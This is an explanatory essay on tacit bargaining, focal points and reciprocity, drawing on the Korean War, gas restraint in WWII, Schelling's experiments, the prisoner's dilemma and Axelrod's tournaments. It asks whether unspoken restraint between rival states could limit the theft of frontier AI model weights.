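# Tacit bargaining, focal points and reciprocity between adversaries, and whether they could restrain the theft of AI models

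## What does it mean for enemies to hold back without an agreement?

During the Korean War of 1950–53, Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea. American intelligence had established this by early 1952, but the United States helped the Soviets keep it secret for about half a century. The two governments signed no agreement, but each avoided a disclosure that could have turned a local war into a general one.

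Adversaries have often kept to limits without an agreement. This is usually called tacit bargaining, in which two sides reach a shared limit through their actions and their expectations of each other, without explicitly exchanging offers. The idea comes from the study of war, but it is also relevant to the newer rivalry between the United States and China to build the most capable AI models. A thief who gets into the right computer can copy such a model. When does restraint without an agreement last, and could it cover the theft of these models?

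The Korean case shows how much fighting can go on inside a limit. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, cites CIA memos reporting that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part in the war, with more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Both sides kept fighting but avoided publicity, which spared them pressure at home to hit back harder. The political scientist Austin Carson calls this "tacit collusion" in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). He argues that secrecy gave the two powers a kind of backstage, where they could exceed the war's public limits without setting off demands for escalation.

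### Why enemies have anything to bargain about

Enemies can have reason to cooperate when some outcomes are worse for both sides than others. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this is true of nearly every real conflict. He wrote that pure conflict, in which whatever one side gains the other loses, would arise in a war of extermination and perhaps nowhere else. A union, for example, wants more of the employer's money but does not want to bankrupt the employer, and it may do best if it never has to strike. Winning a conflict like this means doing well by one's own values, and a state can sometimes do that best by avoiding damage to both sides.

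Enemies' common and opposed interests are parts of one structure. The point is simple, but informed people had missed it. In a 1980 preface to his book, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become a minister in Britain's Labour government. Strachey had always known that enemies could have common interests, but he had assumed that these were separable from their opposed interests until the book persuaded him otherwise.

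A common interest does not produce restraint by itself, however, and restraint does not prove that anyone has bargained.

### Four kinds of restraint that look alike

An observer who sees that a state has not done some harmful thing may be looking at any of four situations.

In tacit restraint, each side holds back because it expects the other to do the same, and would stop holding back if the other stopped. Schelling defined tacit bargaining as bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible, and he had in mind drivers in a traffic jam and neighbours who are not on speaking terms as well as armies. Each side makes offers through its actions. By evacuating a strip of territory or leaving a weapon unused, it shows a limit that the other can match or ignore. The best-known example of such restraint is the truces that soldiers kept in parts of the First World War trenches. The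 limits tend to settle at focal points, which are outcomes that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to expect them.

An informal spoken understanding is a real promise that nobody will put in writing. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended with one. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, Dobrynin (1962) reported that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had confirmed an understanding that the United States would remove its missile bases from Turkey. By his account, Kennedy then handed back the Soviet leader's letter on the subject and would not exchange even the most confidential letters about it, since they might surface one day and wreck his career. As a guarantee, Kennedy could offer only his word, the names of two other officials who knew of the understanding, and a reminder that the president had kept an earlier oral promise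 to withdraw troops from Thailand.

A formal treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Its written form matters less than what a state puts at risk by signing. Lipson (1991) argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that treaties make promises more credible because states stake their national reputation on keeping them. Informal agreements carry a less visible and more equivocal pledge, which is why governments choose them. They are quick and quiet, need no ratification, and are easier to revise or drop.

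The remaining possibility is that a state holds back because it cannot act or does not want to. This involves no bargain, though the result may look just as peaceful.

Real cases rarely fit a single class. Schelling gave the restraint on poison gas in the Second World War as an example of a largely tacit agreement, though one "not without antecedents". Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, points out that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned first use, and that Britain and Germany exchanged pledges to respect the ban when the war began. He also doubts that fear of retaliation in kind explains the restraint. Neither army liked gas. British officers regarded it as a nuisance brought in by civilian chemists, while German doctrine relied on fast movement, which gas would have slowed. Both sides therefore let provocations pass. In 1943, for example,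 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship loaded with mustard bombs and released the gas. Some 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the contaminated water and air, and the Allies tried to cover it up. Inability also played a part. Legro (2000) notes that many of Germany's newest agents were not available in deliverable form when war began and that raw materials ran short, although he grants that fear of Allied retaliation weighed significantly with the armed forces.

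These explanations predict different behavior once the threat of retaliation disappears. Restraint that rests on reciprocity, the practice of answering like with like, should then weaken. With gas it often did not. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore reports that Japan was using gas in China, because India was vulnerable to Japanese gas attack. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, and the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. *The Culture of National Security* adds that the United States did not use gas against Japan even where it offered a clear military advantage and there was no threat of retaliation. Fear of retaliation may have helped to keep gas out of the war in Europe, but it cannot fully explain the restraint, and the case supports tacit bargaining less than Schelling's brief treatment suggests.

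The same caution applies to Korea. If American leaders wanted silence for domestic reasons, whatever the Soviet Union did, then the two governments' interests coincided and neither government was rewarding the other. Carson's evidence that both feared escalation fits a tacit bargain well, but it does not quite rule out this explanation.

The border between tacit and spoken limits is also blurred. Schelling saw a gradation from silence through partial communication to full negotiation. Masters and Devine, in *Are Cold War Spy-Craft Norms Fading?*, describe a "gentlemen's agreement" under which American and Soviet intelligence services did not attack each other physically. This is the recollection of one man, the CIA veteran Jack Devine, and he names no meeting at which anyone made the agreement. Its scope was open to dispute. In 1996 the FBI arrested Vladimir Galkin, a retired KGB officer,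 when he arrived in the United States for a trade show, and the Russian Foreign Ministry protested that this broke an unwritten agreement between the two sides. With no text to consult, even American agencies could disagree about how to treat him. The CIA and the State Department did not share the FBI's view of Galkin as a wanted felon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Honor Among Spies*.

### The prisoner's dilemma

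Two adversaries may fail to hold back even when both would be better off if both did. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model of this failure called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, here State A and State B, each decide whether to hold back from a harmful act or to cheat, without knowing the other's choice in advance. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better.

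| | B holds back | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. T is the temptation to cheat while the other state holds back (5), R is the reward for mutual restraint (3), P is the punishment for mutual cheating (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for holding back while the other state cheats (0). The exact figures are a convention, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. Theorists usually also require that 2R exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that the two states cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other.

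If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by cheating. Cheating is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way. Both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Mutual cheating is the only equilibrium of this game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that equilibria matter for prediction because if everyone expected some other outcome, at least one player would have a reason to depart from it, and the expectation would prove wrong. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by cheating.

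Some rivalries have a different structure. In the stag hunt, as Myerson sets it out, two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive ones get 20 each. If one is aggressive and the other friendly, the aggressive player gets 40 and the friendly one gets nothing. Mutual friendliness is an equilibrium because a player facing a friendly opponent gets more by being friendly (50) than by being aggressive (40). Mutual aggression is also an equilibrium, because a player facing an aggressive opponent gets 20 by being aggressive and nothing by being friendly. Two sides stuck in mutual aggression can therefore escape it if each comes to expect the other to be friendly. Such trust does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, cheating earns a state 1 point more than holding back if the other side cheats, and 2 points more if the other side holds back.

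A promise alone doesn't help either. If A and B swear to hold back and then face the same table, each still does better by cheating. A treaty changes the outcome only if it changes the numbers in the table. Suppose a state that breaks a signed pledge loses 3 points of reputation. Cheating while the other side holds back is then worth 2 instead of 5. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so holding back becomes worthwhile. These figures illustrate Lipson's argument about treaties. A tacit limit involves no public pledge, so something else has to make states keep to it.

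Restraint can come from the prospect of future dealings, since states rarely face each other only once. In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, and each can respond to what the other did earlier. The payoffs of each round stay as they are in the table, but a choice made now can change the other side's later choices, so a state tempted by the payoff of 5 has to weigh it against what it may lose afterwards. The best-known strategy for responding in this way is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move.

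The discount factor, written δ (delta), is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 today, and the same payoff one round later is worth 2.43. A payoff of 3 in every round, continued forever, is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 30, while a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10. The gap of 20 is much larger than the payoff of 5 from cheating once. At δ = 0.2, the endless stream of 3s is worth only 3.75, which is less than the 5 from cheating once.

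The discount factor, δ, combines patience with the chance of another round. A government may care a great deal about the next decade and still have a low δ if it thinks the contest will soon end.

Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. If each state expects the other to cheat in every round no matter what, neither gains by holding back alone, so endless mutual cheating remains an equilibrium.

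### What there is to steal

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs are good. The trained weights hold almost everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable hardware and software.

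Weights are also just data. A model with a trillion of them, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Weight theft means copying the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps them on its own machines and lets customers send in questions and receive answers. The owner still has the original after the theft. The weights of an open-weight model can't be stolen in this way, because the developer has published them for anyone to download.

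Another way to copy what a closed model can do is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. An outsider can do the same, with or without the owner's permission, by asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. The outsider needs access to the model's answers but does not have to break into the machines that hold its weights. The resulting imitation has different weights and may perform much worse than the original on anything the questions did not cover.

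A copy of a model's weights is worth more than a description of the model because the thief does not have to build the model. A full account of the design, data and training method would be valuable, but its holder would still have to assemble the data, find the chips, pay for the training run and get through the failures, just as someone who steals the drawings of a fighter aircraft still has to build the aircraft. A thief with the weights can run as many copies of the finished model as the available hardware allows. The thief can also retrain it for new purposes, remove its safeguards, and keep using it after the developer has cut off every customer account.

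This advantage has limits. Running a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware. A stolen copy also becomes outdated as the owner moves on to the next model, unless the thief can improve it. The weights reveal little about how to train a successor, and a description of the training process might be more useful for that purpose.

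## How can enemies settle on a limit without talking?

Repeated dealings can sustain many different limits, so two states that would both gain from holding back still have to settle on the same one. If one government takes the limit to be "no raids on cities" and the other takes it to be "no raids on capitals", a raid on a provincial city looks like a breach to the first and like restraint to the second. Governments that talk to each other can clear this up. Schelling examined how governments that don't talk can settle on a limit in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), which became the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He had no military experience, as Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* points out, and his article discusses examples involving department stores, parachutes and tax bills before it turns to war.

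### Meeting without a plan

A man loses his wife in a department store, and they have not agreed where to meet if this happens. He has to guess where she will go, but she will go where she expects him to go, which depends on where she thinks he expects her to go, and so on. They will probably find each other anyway if the store has a focal point, such as a single information booth. The place need not be convenient, but it should be unique, so the lost-and-found counter is no use if the store has several.

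Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on what he called an unscientific sample. In one, two parachutists who cannot talk land at unknown spots on the same map and must meet quickly to be rescued. Seven of eight respondents went to the bridge. On another map, which had one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and so would all have met, while the four who chose a crossroads picked four different ones. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads, so houses are not more conspicuous than crossroads in general.

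He got similar results without maps. When people tried to name the same side of a coin as a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Of 41 people who tried to tick the same square in a four-by-four grid, 24 ticked the top left corner. When people had to meet in New York without arranging a place or time, more than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. Schelling put that question to people in New Haven, whose trains run to Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have chosen a different place.

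These were parlour games with no comparison group. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) added one in *The Nature of Salience*. They asked some people to name any flower, year, colour or number they liked, and told others to try to match the answer of an anonymous partner in the room. The table shows the percentage who gave certain answers, as reported in Geurts (2015), *Common salience*.

| Answer | Free choice | Trying to match a partner |
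|---|---|---|
| Rose | 35.2 | 66.7 |
| Blue | 38.6 | 27.8 |
| Red | 33.0 | 58.9 |
| The year 1990 | 6.8 | 61.1 |
| The number 1 | 4.5 | 40.0 |

Blue was the favourite colour, but most people thought a partner was more likely to say red. Few people chose the year 1990 or the number 1 when they had no need to match, but both became the most common answers when they did. Given these answers, two people picked at random would have named the same year about 39 per cent of the time when trying to match, and a few per cent of the time otherwise. People were evidently looking for an answer that would stand out to everyone, even if another stood out more to them. Later experimenters have widely replicated the finding, according to Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*.

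### When the two sides want different things

Enemies do not have identical interests, so Schelling next supposed that the parachutists dislike walking and that each wants to meet near his own landing place. If the bridge is the only obvious spot, the one who landed far from it has to walk there, because he cannot propose another. Schelling noticed that a parachutist can benefit from being unable to receive messages. If he announces his position and says that his radio cannot receive, the other has to come to him.

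A coin game shows the logic. A and B each name heads or tails. If both say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both say tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3. If they differ, neither gets anything. In Schelling's sample, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's said heads. A player in B's position could therefore expect more from accepting the smaller prize and saying heads (16/22 × $2, or $1.45) than from holding out for tails (6/22 × $3, or 82 cents).

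People could also divide money without talking. Two players could share $100 if their written claims totaled no more than that, and 36 of 40 claimed exactly $50. Dividing territory was harder. Schelling gave two opposing commanders a map and told each to occupy as much of it as possible without a clash, so both had to draw practically the same line. Twenty-eight players drew their line exactly along a river that crossed the map, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines. If those 15 had faced only one another, only one of the 56 possible pairings would have avoided a clash.

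Schelling concluded that the need to agree overrides the disagreement, but his results only partly support this. In the plain coin game, a random pair would have matched about 76 per cent of the time. When one player stood to earn a dollar more than the other, the figure fell to 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if both had chosen at random.

In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich reported a sharper drop. They told people to imagine having to pick the same Chicago skyscraper as a stranger. With equal prizes, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, enough for random pairs to match 82 per cent of the time. With prizes of $100 for one player and $101 for the other, only 60 per cent of 99 people chose it, so random pairs would match barely more often than if they had tossed coins.

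Their games with options called X and Y gave similar results. When a match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X. When it paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, only 52 per cent did, and random pairs would have matched just 38 per cent of the time, worse than chance. Players who would get the extra ten cents from X chose it less often than the other players did, so each side tended to give way to the other. When the larger prize was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that paid them more, and pairs failed to match because neither side gave way. Later experimenters broadly reproduced these results, and tripling the stakes did not help players coordinate.

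This would be bad for rivals, who rarely gain equally from anything. But someone choosing between two lists of payoffs has little else to go on, while governments often divide up things that lie nearer to one side than the other. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of nearness in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*. Two players saw a nine-by-nine grid containing a base for each player and two valuable discs. Each player privately claimed one or both discs, and if their claims overlapped, neither got anything. In some layouts one disc lay near each base, while in others the positions favoured neither player. The table gives the percentage of the available money that random pairs would have collected.

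| Value of the two discs | One disc near each base | Neutral layout |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4 | 46.7 |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8 | 48.6 |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4 | 45.7 |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9 | 35.0 |

Nearness still helped when the discs differed moderately in value. When they were worth 10 and 1, its remaining effect was too small to be statistically significant. Enemies are therefore unlikely to settle on an unspoken limit that burdens one side far more than the other, however conspicuous it is.

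People seem to follow such cues less readily when they don't know whether their interests clash. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) found that players claimed the near disc less often when they saw only their own values for the discs than when they knew for certain that both wanted the same one. Governments, too, usually have to guess what a limit is worth to the other side. Deciding through committees may help them. In an experiment by Sitzia and Zheng that Isoni and colleagues describe, two people deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did. But the evidence comes mostly from people who met once and played for small sums, whereas governments can lose far more by misjudging a limit, though they may get a second try.

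### Why "none" is easier to share than "some"

In a limited war, governments are in much the same position as the two commanders with the map. Each wants an advantage, both want to avoid something worse, and talking is difficult. Schelling concluded that the terms of a silent agreement have to differ from the alternatives in kind and not only in degree. He also concluded that the two sides have to accept whatever limit the situation offers, even if it favours one of them or causes both needless trouble.

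Suppose a state uses ten small nuclear weapons and means to stop there. Its enemy cannot tell whether these are all it will use or the first ten of fifty, and does not know whether a reply with twelve would count as keeping to the limit. A limit of zero avoids this difficulty. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling considers rules that might permit some nuclear weapons, such as using them only on troops in the field or only in desperate situations. Such rules leave unclear how near to a village the troops may be, or how desperate the situation must be. "No gas" had the same advantage over "some gas" in the Second World War. A limit on stealing AI models would also have to differ in kind from the alternatives, as "no copying of weights" does, unlike "not too much copying".

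Schelling saw the pattern in American help to the French in Indochina, where the United States sent material but no people. It could have sent air forces too, and stopping short of ground forces would still have been a recognisable limit. If it had sent a few soldiers, it would have had no comparable way to show that no more would follow. The Formosa Strait, between mainland China and Taiwan, worked as a boundary partly because water helps the defender, but also because an army that crosses a strait cannot pass the move off as a small adjustment to the line.

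A broken limit is hard to replace, so one side may even accept a local defeat under an awkward rule rather than risk the fighting spreading before both sides find another. Schelling therefore saw a danger in answering an attack somewhere other than where it happened. A state that does so abandons the boundary implied by the attack and leaves its enemy to guess at the new one. The same worry applies to linked retaliation, in which a state answers a breach in one field with action in another, such as trade sanctions for a theft.

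### The limits of the Korean War

In June 1950 North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line of latitude where the United States and the Soviet Union had divided Korea in 1945. American-led United Nations forces drove them back, and in October crossed the parallel on the way to the Yalu River, which forms much of the border with China. China then entered the war and pushed the UN forces south again. By mid-1951 the front had settled near the parallel, and it moved little before the armistice of 1953.

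Schelling thought the 38th parallel was a powerful focus for a stalemate. Its main rival was the narrow waist of the Korean peninsula to the north. The waist offered a shorter line to defend, but Schelling also cared about what each side could infer from a halt there. An enemy need not conclude that an army advancing to the waist would go further, or that one falling back to it was beaten.

But the parallel is weak evidence for his theory. Each side crossed it when expecting to win, so the line restrained neither side until neither could advance without heavy losses. When armistice talks began in July 1951, the Chinese and North Koreans proposed the parallel as the dividing line. The United Nations side held out for the actual front, which was easier to defend, and got it. The line that divides Korea today crosses the parallel at an angle.

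The outer limits held much better. The fighting stayed on and around the peninsula, although the airfields in Manchuria were a tempting target for American aircraft, and the American bases in Japan were one for the other side. Schelling called the Yalu "doubly distinctive" because it was both a river and a national border. American commanders observed it so strictly that they had their pilots bomb only the Korean ends of the bridges. Some pilots did chase enemy fighters across the river, but the United States never began a bombing campaign against Manchuria. It also used no atomic weapons, a limit that was much easier to recognise than one on their size would have been.

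American leaders had other reasons to keep the war small, including fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union while they had Europe to defend. Focal points can explain where a limit falls once both sides want one, but not why they want it, and Schelling did not claim otherwise. He thought that Korea staying limited and gas going unused were better evidence that limited war was possible than all his puzzles.

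### When the sides can talk

Schelling argued that negotiators need obvious stopping points, such as rivers and round numbers, even when they can discuss every detail. In most bargains, there is a range of outcomes that both sides would prefer over no agreement. Suppose one side would accept any share from 40 to 60 per cent, and the other would concede any share in that range. Whatever figure they are discussing, at least one of them would give up a little more, and the other probably knows it. They can stop only at a figure from which neither expects the other to retreat. A negotiator who has come down from 60 per cent can hold firm at 50, but at 49 would look ready to keep conceding.

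Governments arguing over contributions to UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, dropped many different formulas in favour of 1 per cent of gross national product. Oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on a 50–50 split within a few years of the Second World War. Much bargaining skill therefore lies in framing the question, since a committee that calls payments "dues" will find a different division natural from one that calls them "taxes".

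In a 2014 experiment, Isoni and colleagues used the grid and discs again but let the players bargain openly, with 90 seconds to revise their claims in full view of each other. The players made sure no money went unclaimed, then looked for the most equal split. The position of the discs affected only who got the larger share when several splits were equally good by those standards. Arbitrary cues therefore have less influence on open bargaining than Schelling supposed, at least when both sides can see what each would get.

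A single message can make coordination much more likely. Cooper and colleagues (1993), whose results appear in the same review, used a game in which one outcome gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other reversed these amounts. Without communication, pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 62 per cent when the first player chose earlier, even though the second could not see the choice, and to 96 per cent when the first player could send a non-binding message.

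Schelling expected one-sided statements to work. If one of two people on a plane idly says that in an emergency he would head for the highest hill, and they then have to jump, the other will probably go to the hill even if he hates climbing. Likewise, a government can name a limit that its adversary may follow without ever replying. But Schelling also saw why an adversary might avoid discussing limits at all. In the 1950s the United States was more likely to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if it believed that the exchange would stay limited. The Soviet Union therefore had a reason to keep the United States unsure whether it would.

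### Can anyone tell beforehand what will stand out?

Almost any stopping place can look obvious after the event. If the Korean front had settled at the peninsula's waist, that would now be the textbook example. Schelling himself guessed wrong at least once. He invented an election in which two candidates had tied on the first ballot and everyone wanted to vote for the eventual winner. He meant it to show how hard a tie makes coordination, but 16 of 18 people chose the same candidate, apparently because his name came earlier in the list.

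Small changes in the description can also move the focal point. In another puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill without talking, and 12 of 16 respondents split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people split the bill equally.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by first finding out which option people choose when their interests coincide, as Crawford and colleagues did with X and Y, and then using the result to predict what people will choose when their interests conflict. Crawford and colleagues' prediction failed, which shows that the theory can be tested. But researchers can't run the same preliminary experiment on two governments.

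Rivals from different cultures may also respond to different cues. In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) had more than 1,000 people, most of them from India and the United States, play an online game with two lopsided outcomes and an equal one whose total payoff was slightly smaller. When the experimenters made one of the lopsided outcomes stand out, Indians were more likely than Americans to go along with it. Americans responded more strongly when the equal outcome stood out. An American who assumed that both players would naturally settle on equal shares could therefore misjudge an Indian partner.

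Distant rivals may still be able to settle on limits without talking. Governments that have studied each other for decades know more about each other than strangers online do, although *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant* (Gächter, Starmer and colleagues, 2021) concludes that closeness does not always help people coordinate. Limits such as zero, a coastline or a river probably depend less on shared culture than a fair division does, but two governments may still disagree about what counts as crossing them.

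### How the guessing stops

The case of the couple in the department store still puzzles philosophers. Geurts sets out Margaret Gilbert's 1989 argument that a player has no reason to choose an option merely because it stands out. Each player has a reason to choose it only if the other will, so neither ever arrives at a reason. Geurts replies that people are imperfect reasoners, and that it is sensible for them to allow for this in one another.

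Level-k theory, a psychological account, supposes that people take only a few steps of this kind. Some follow their first impulse, some choose the best response to people who do that, and some choose the best response to the second group. Crawford and colleagues thought this could explain the failures in their games. The economist Robert Sugden, who worked on the flower and colour study, has long argued for another possibility, team reasoning. Players who reason as a team ask "what should we do?" and then each do their part. They can reach the answer "both go to the bridge" without first predicting what the other person will do.

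The evidence suggests that people use both. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) found that people were readier to reason as a team when the jointly best outcome also gave more equal payoffs than the others. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) used the discs again and found more support for team reasoning. Players again tended to claim the discs near them, though some players favoured by the layout did not take the advantage.

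In virtual bargaining, a theory developed by the psychologists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater with several colleagues, each side works out what the two would agree to if they could talk, then acts as though they had agreed to it. The theory does not require the two sides to be thought of as a team, which would be odd for enemies. In one of their experiments, a player who could see which boxes held prizes marked boxes with tokens to guide a partner who could not. A token usually meant "open this". But when the player had one token and only one box was harmful, many pairs took the token to mean "avoid this" without any discussion.

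Schelling had come close to this idea when he suggested that the couple might ask where they would have agreed to meet. The idea suits enemies better than team reasoning does, because they can imagine a hard bargain as easily as a friendly one. But Schelling warned that focal points may change when people can speak. Two commanders with a telephone might trade a hill for a village and agree on a crooked line that both prefer to the river. Without the telephone, neither can tell which of many possible trades the other has in mind, so the river is the safer guess.

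## How does reciprocity keep a limit in place?

Two governments that have settled on a river as their limit can each still gain by crossing it. But each may stay on its own side for fear that crossing would end the other's restraint.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this kind of reciprocity around 1980. He wanted to know how a player should act in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found no clear answer in existing research. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation* (2023), he recalls letting the social scientist James March play against a computer program. After a few moves, March was delighted to be ahead of the program but had not noticed that both were doing poorly.

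### Two tournaments

Axelrod then asked game theorists to write programs to play for them, and described the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added a program that chose at random. Every program played every other program and a copy of itself, in matches of 200 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs that always held back would score 600 each, and two that always cheated would score 200 each.

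Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it. The eight programs that never cheated first, or did so only in the last few rounds, took the top eight places. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

A program called Joss shows why programs that cheated first lost so many points. It played tit for tat, except that after the other side held back, it still cheated a tenth of the time. In one match against tit for tat, both held back until Joss cheated in the sixth round. Tit for tat cheated in the seventh, Joss retaliated in the eighth, and they kept alternating. When Joss cheated unprovoked again in round 25, the two chains of retaliation overlapped, and both programs cheated in every remaining round. Joss won the match by 241 points to 236, but each could have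 scored 600.

"Tit for two tats", which cheats only after the other side has cheated twice in a row, would have won the tournament ahead of tit for tat, with 532 points. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample, but nobody entered it.

He then published his analysis and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries. Each round now had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, so δ was 0.99654 and no program could plan to cheat in the final round. Matches lasted 151 rounds on average, and two programs that never cheated each other would each score 453 points in a match of that length. Everyone knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, but only Rapoport entered it, and it won again with 434.7 points.

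Tit for two tats came 24th. One program that exploited it was Tester, which cheated in the first round to test the other program's response. If the other program retaliated, Tester cooperated once and then played tit for tat. If not, Tester soon began cheating in every other round. Tit for two tats never retaliated, because Tester never cheated twice in a row. But Tester provoked enough retaliation from other programs to finish 46th.

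### What the winner did right

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It does not cheat first, it retaliates when the other side cheats, it forgives after retaliating, and it is clear enough for the other side to understand.

The tournaments strongly supported not cheating first. In the second, 14 of the top 15 programs followed this rule and 14 of the bottom 15 did not. In a short summary of his book, Axelrod writes that he had expected it to be better to be slow to anger, but found that the longer a player lets cheating go unanswered, the more the other side learns that cheating works. On forgiveness, he pointed to a program in the first tournament that never cooperated again after a single breach and scored lowest of the top eight. The evidence for clarity is weaker because tit for tat was already well known, so contestants could design their programs to get along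 with it.

Tit for tat can never outscore the program it is playing, because it never cheats more often than the other side. It won the tournaments by doing fairly well against almost everyone. But a state with one main rival has no other matches in which to make up for a bad one, so it needs to know whether reciprocity will restrain that particular rival. Some algebra helps to answer this.

### How much the future has to count

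Suppose State B uses permanent punishment, holding back until State A cheats and then cheating forever. If A cheats now, its best course afterwards is to keep cheating, because B will never hold back again.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's payoff if it holds back** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **A's payoff if it cheats** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weight of the round today** | 1 | δ | δ² | δ³ |

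Cheating gains A 2 points in the first round and loses it 2 points in every later round. Continued forever, holding back is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

and cheating is worth

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. At 1/2, holding back (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on) and cheating (5 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on) both bring a total of 6.

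Tit for tat punishes less severely, so it leaves A another option. A can cheat, accept one round of punishment while holding back, and then cheat again. Its payoffs are then 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth

T + δS + δ²T + δ³S + … = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²).

For A to prefer steady restraint, R/(1 − δ) has to be at least this large. Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), the condition reduces to R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS. This compares two rounds of restraint with one round of cheating and one of being cheated. Rearranging gives

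δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 2/3. Axelrod proved that A has no better plan to consider. Tit for tat remembers only the last move, so the best way to exploit it is to repeat some pattern of one or two moves. The table shows what A's three plans are worth against tit for tat.

| δ | Always hold back | Always cheat | Cheat every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
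| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

These thresholds are not very demanding. If a government cares about future rounds as much as the present one, δ is the chance of another round, and a δ of 2/3 corresponds to a contest that lasts three rounds on average. But the thresholds depend on the payoffs. If mutual cheating were worth 2 points instead of 1, permanent punishment would need a δ of 2/3 instead of 1/2 to deter cheating, because the punishment would be milder.

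Tit for tat also has a weakness that the table does not show, which is that the threat to retaliate may not be credible. Suppose A cheats once and B expects A to play tit for tat from then on. If B retaliates, the two will take turns cheating each other, and B's points will alternate between 5 and 0, starting with 5. If B lets the breach pass, both will return to 3 points a round. Whenever δ is above 2/3, B does better by letting it pass, and A may cheat because it expects B to do so. Permanent punishment is more credible, because once both sides are cheating neither gains by stopping alone. However, it means that one breach, or one mistake, ends restraint for good.

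Neither strategy works if both sides know which round will be the last. Both will cheat in that round because neither can be punished for it later. Restraint in the second-to-last round therefore gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

### Many limits can last

Permanent punishment can sustain many patterns of behaviour besides complete restraint. Game theorists proved this result, known as the folk theorem, in the early 1950s. If both sides care enough about the future, they can sustain any pattern that gives each of them, on average, more than it could guarantee for itself. In this game, a state can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always cheating.

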